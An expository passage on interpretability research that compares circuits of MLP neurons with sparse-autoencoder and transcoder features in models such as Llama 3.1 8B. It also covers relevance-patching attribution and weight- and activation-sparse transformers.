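The MLP's nonlinear function acts on each of these activations separately, so it can keep one near zero without affecting the others. This makes it easy for the model to use one activation for one distinction, such as whether the subject is plural. Suppose two activations are $(3,\,0)$. The same state would be about $(2.1,\,-2.1)$ along axes rotated by 45 degrees, so describing it would take two nonzero numbers instead of one.

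The MLP's final matrix similarly spreads the information out. It turns the activation of 3 into 3 times a fixed direction in the residual stream, which has 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B. If this direction had equal components along all the coordinates, and each affected the answer equally, preserving half of the activation's effect would require 2,048 coordinates of the MLP output.

On Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues suggest that the privileged basis is the reason, and the attribution scores fit this. A few MLP activations had much higher scores than the rest, so a small selection captured more of the total effect. With integrated gradients, the circuits still needed somewhat more MLP activations than SAE features.

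### How RelP assigns credit

Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by changing the attribution method. They used *relevance patching* (RelP), which they developed at the same time as another group. That group, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, designed the method to avoid the noisy gradients of deep models. RelP treats parts of the model's nonlinear operations as constants when computing gradients:

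| Operation | What RelP does in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation, which divides a vector by its overall size | Holds the divisor constant |
| The MLP's nonlinear function, $x\,\sigma(x)$ | Holds $\sigma(x)$ constant |
| Attention, $\sum_j A_{ij}\mathbf v_j$ | Holds the attention weights $A_{ij}$ constant |
| Multiplying two numbers inside the MLP | Halves the gradient |

For the agreement task, the procedure has four steps:

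1. Run the model on both prompts of a pair and record how much each unit's activation differs.
2. Compute the gradient of the logit difference with respect to each unit on the original prompt, using the rules in the table.
3. Multiply each difference by the gradient, and average over the training pairs.
4. Keep the highest-scoring units, ablate the others in the unmodified model, and measure faithfulness and completeness.

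The halving rule prevents double counting. Llama's MLPs are *gated*, meaning they multiply two numbers that both depend on the input. If these numbers are $2x$ and $3x$, their product is $6x^2$. At $x=1$ the product is 6 but its gradient is 12, so multiplying the input by the gradient would give 12 units of credit for an output of 6. Halving the gradient corrects this and keeps the total credit the same from layer to layer.

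With RelP, about 200 MLP activations gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. SAE features for the MLP outputs did equally well, though RelP improved their results only slightly. RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten in this experiment.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked the estimates against interventions on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for the simple gradient estimate. They repeated the agreement experiment on Pythia-70M, using three of the four structures and the same kind of neuron as Marks and colleagues. About 100 features still explained most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Better attribution therefore wasn't enough to close the gap between features and neurons in this model. Arora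 and colleagues didn't test Pythia-70M, so it isn't known whether its MLP activations would do as well as Llama's.

### How even was the comparison?

For each structure, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of prompts to find the circuits and another 40 to test them. Forty pairs are enough to reveal a hundredfold difference in size, but too few to distinguish two methods that score nearly the same. The test prompts follow the same templates as the training prompts, so the scores don't show which circuits would predict the model's behaviour on new kinds of sentence.

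The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and had 8 times as many features as the activations have dimensions. The search could therefore choose from 32,768 features per layer, compared with 14,336 MLP activations. The SAEs' error terms could also enter the circuit as nodes. Both choices favour the SAEs, which makes the neurons' result more impressive. But the comparison used only one set of SAEs, and better ones might give smaller circuits.

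Results on Gemma 2 partly address that concern. Arora and colleagues tested the 2-billion-parameter model with SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and the 9-billion-parameter model with the smaller SAEs. MLP activations again gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs, about 100 times smaller in the 2-billion-parameter model. The wider SAEs did not give noticeably smaller circuits than the narrower ones. But the researchers describe MLP activations as approaching the SAEs' performance on Gemma, a weaker result than the tie on Llama.

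Prompt pairs make the search much easier because the changed prompt isolates the one property that matters, but for many behaviours nobody knows in advance what to change. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the Llama experiment using only the original prompts and measuring each activation relative to zero. MLP activations still gave good scores with considerably smaller circuits than the other units.

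A list of 200 neurons also leaves out how they are connected. To raise faithfulness above 80%, the researchers started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 connections, too many for anyone to read in a diagram.

Neurons matched sparse features only when the neurons were MLP activations. Mueller and colleagues concluded that SAE features are "not better than neurons", but their neurons were coordinates of the residual stream, the kind that did badly on subject–verb agreement. The two results therefore support each other less directly than their wording suggests.

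### The state-capital circuit

A neuron circuit could be small and faithful but still impossible to understand. To see whether neurons can also reveal steps of reasoning, Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version of the model trained for conversation, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers at Anthropic had traced the same kind of question with a cross-layer transcoder and found features for the intermediate step, Texas, and the answer, Austin.

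Arora and colleagues kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the model's five highest logits. They excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit they traced. This left 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. A language model had written the descriptions from text that activates each neuron.

The 23 neurons fell into six groups that matched the groups of features in the earlier work. The researchers then *steered* each group by multiplying its activations by a constant between −4 and 4, and looked at the model's new top answer.

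| Group | Neurons | Result of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | A different top answer |
| State | 6 | No change in the top answer |
| Dallas | 2 | A different top answer |
| Texas | 2 | Suppressing it gave capitals of other states |
| Say a capital | 4 | A different top answer |
| Say Austin | 3 | A different top answer |

The result for "Texas" is good evidence for an intermediate step, because the model still named a capital, but of the wrong state. The researchers also tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 questions about different cities. By setting its activation to between zero and twice its normal value, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of them.

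This shows that neurons can reproduce the main finding of the feature study. But the 23 neurons are less than a tenth of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. The other 234 might do something the six groups leave out. Some labels are also imprecise. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un".

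### Are neurons as easy to read?

If two circuits are equally small and faithful, the better explanation is the one a person can understand. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that neuron circuits are hard to interpret because individual neurons respond to unrelated concepts, and that SAE features are clearer but take a lot of computation to search.

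Crowdworkers in a study by Marks and colleagues rated features significantly more interpretable than neurons, which seems to support this. Marks and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise professions from texts in which gender perfectly predicted the profession. Its accuracy was 61.9% on balanced texts, where gender no longer predicted profession. Accuracy rose to 88.5% after a person removed the features that looked irrelevant to profession, and to 75.5% in a comparison that removed neurons instead. However, both results used coordinates without a privileged basis, so they provide little evidence about MLP activations.

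The neuron labels in the agreement circuits are a more direct problem for the neuron account. Arora and colleagues examined a circuit of 500 MLP activations for prompts like "The secretaries near the cars". Neuron 12056 in layer 19 had one of the highest scores at the subject. Its automatic label for positive activations is about the Portuguese word "podem", and its label for negative activations is about direct references to objects or concepts, so neither suggests subject–verb agreement. Arora and colleagues then read the texts themselves and found that the neuron is negative on plural subjects in English and positive, though less consistently, on plural verbs meaning "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Someone relying on the labels would have missed that the neuron has something to do with grammatical number.

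Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons look clearer when they are strongly active. They compared neurons with transcoders, which replace MLPs and so are a closer comparison to MLP activations than SAEs are. When the tests used only the strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to tell apart as transcoder features. When the tests included weaker activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably and the features did better. A neuron may therefore have one clear meaning in the texts people usually look at and several others in the rest.

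The same researchers found both advantages and disadvantages for neurons on other tests:

- **Replacing the MLP.** They kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B, and added a trained linear map to correct the MLP's output. The model's predictions then stayed closer to the original than they did with transcoders. Without the correction, the neurons did badly. The transcoders reconstructed the MLP output better, which suggests that part of what they reconstruct has little influence on the model's predictions.
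- **Recognising two-word phrases.** For 1,500 common phrases, the researchers picked the best single unit of each kind and looked at the text that activated it most. The transcoder feature was active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none.
- **Separating mixed meanings.** When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several meanings each are active in layer 22. Transcoder features there combine two to four neurons and respond to "red" alone.

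The last two results are the clearest cases where features show something that single neurons don't. But Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model uses such features. A dictionary can have a feature for a phrase simply because the phrase is common, even if no later part of the model treats the phrase as a unit.

In late layers, the choice between features and neurons often makes little difference. In several models, transcoder features that copy a single neuron account for more than half of all feature activity in those layers. They are active only about a third as often as the neurons they copy, so they may keep a neuron's main meaning and leave out its other meanings. These features are much rarer in early layers.

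### Grouping neurons and testing other tasks

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need a principled way to group the neurons. In *ADAG* (2026), the same four researchers describe a method for grouping a circuit's neurons and having a language model summarise what activates each group and how it affects the output. They applied the method to the state-capital questions and to prompts where a model gives harmful medical advice. The need for grouping doesn't favour features over neurons, because feature circuits need it too. Marks and colleagues summarised even their 86-node feature circuit in groups.

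A more serious limitation is that the tie comes from one family of tasks. The tasks for all four structures depend on whether a noun is singular or plural, a distinction that matters in nearly every English sentence. A model would benefit from having neurons dedicated to such a common distinction. Rarer properties might have to share neurons, as the test on two-word phrases suggests. Features could then have an advantage that tests of subject–verb agreement can't reveal.

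Arora and colleagues did find useful neurons for other tasks. For each possible last digit of a sum, at least one neuron had an attribution score that did well at separating addition problems whose answer ends in that digit from the rest. But they didn't compare the faithfulness of neuron and feature circuits on these problems, so the results show that neurons can work there but don't show that they work as well as features.

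Any comparison also depends on how well the attribution method ranks each kind of unit, as the improvement from RelP showed. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns the ranking directly. At each training step, the method picks a circuit size at random, keeps that many of the highest-ranked units, ablates most of the rest, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's answer. It leads the public MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry.

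*Matryoshka attribution* also adds MLP activations, SAE features, and combinations of MLP activations and attention heads to the benchmark. The tasks include subject–verb agreement and several kinds of arithmetic. To reward small circuits, the paper proposes a score called *compactness*, which measures how often a circuit still prefers the right answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Researchers could use such a method to compare neurons and features on more tasks, with less risk that one kind of unit scores better only because gradients suit it better.

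### Why the result may not extend to attention heads

The argument for MLP activations depends on a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. An attention head applies no such function to the information it moves. Its nonlinear step, the softmax, acts on the scores between tokens and determines where the head attends. As with the residual stream, one could rotate the 64 numbers that a head in GPT-2 Small copies from other tokens and adjust the surrounding matrices to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers who want to split a head into smaller parts therefore need a set of directions other than the head's own coordinates.

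The neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement also leave the attention heads active. For "The secretaries near the cars", the labelled neurons at "secretaries" and "near" are mostly in the middle layers and respond to whether the noun is plural. The labelled neurons at "cars" are mostly in late layers and respond to the form of the upcoming verb. Attention has to carry the information about the noun to "cars", but the neuron circuit doesn't explain how.

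This omission would matter much more in IOI, where the name movers give the right answer because they attend to the right name. A list of MLP activations can't capture what the S-inhibition heads write to direct that attention. RelP wouldn't find it either, because it holds the attention weights constant. RelP also improved the estimates less for attention outputs than for MLP outputs on the IOI prompts that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested.

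The models also differ. GPT-2 Small's MLPs aren't gated, and Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may help newer models keep their activations sparse. The tie on Llama is therefore only suggestive, even for the MLPs in the older circuits. It is most relevant to the greater-than circuit, where the MLPs do most of the computation.

### Models trained to be sparse

Another way to get simple circuits is to train a model whose units are easier to interpret, so no dictionary is needed. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from OpenAI, describes models trained on Python code. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

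The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still did well when they replaced all activations outside it with their averages. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss.

The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another indicates whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. This circuit includes the attention step, which the neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement leave out.

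The researchers also used another circuit to predict correctly how the model would respond to new prompts. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. An attention head estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, so a very long list should dilute the signal. When the researchers lengthened nested lists, the model started closing them with a single bracket. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the prediction also held outside the sparse model.

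These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers consider them unlikely ever to match the best models. Explaining each circuit took about a day of work, and the three tasks were chosen because they looked simple. In harder tasks, some neurons still had several meanings.

The researchers also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary, dense ones. They trained a sparse model along with *bridges*, which translate activations between it and an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. A bridge resembles an SAE whose features are the sparse model's activations, so an imperfect translation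 could hide part of the computation, much as an error term does.

Korznikov and colleagues compared a transcoder with an SAE on a small model called the Sparse Transformer. It limits activations instead of weights, with only eight neurons per MLP active on each token. A language model used short descriptions of the neurons to predict whether each would be active on new text, and was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. Making the ordinary model's MLPs as wide as the sparse model's raised accuracy only to 66.7%, so most of the improvement came from the limit on active neurons.

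The circuits were small too. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons preserved 95% of the probability of "eat", and ablating them reduced it to a fifth. Of 15 other prompts, 14 needed at most 50 neurons to preserve 95%, with a median of 12. These numbers aren't comparable with the 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement because each circuit explains a single prediction by a small model with a simple vocabulary.

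The sparse model's main drawback is its extra width, since it needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the ordinary model's loss. Based on 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues estimate that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant. They haven't tested whether this holds beyond five-layer models trained on children's stories.

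They also trained an ordinary MLP, with 1,024 neurons and no limit on activity, to imitate one of the sparse MLPs. For each ordinary neuron, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the associated activity. One ordinary neuron combined signals related to parts of the body, expressions of time and the word "they". Compression can therefore produce neurons with many unrelated meanings, as the superposition account predicts. The neurons in Llama may not be equally mixed, however, because the imitation had only an eighth as many neurons as the original and was trained only to copy its output.
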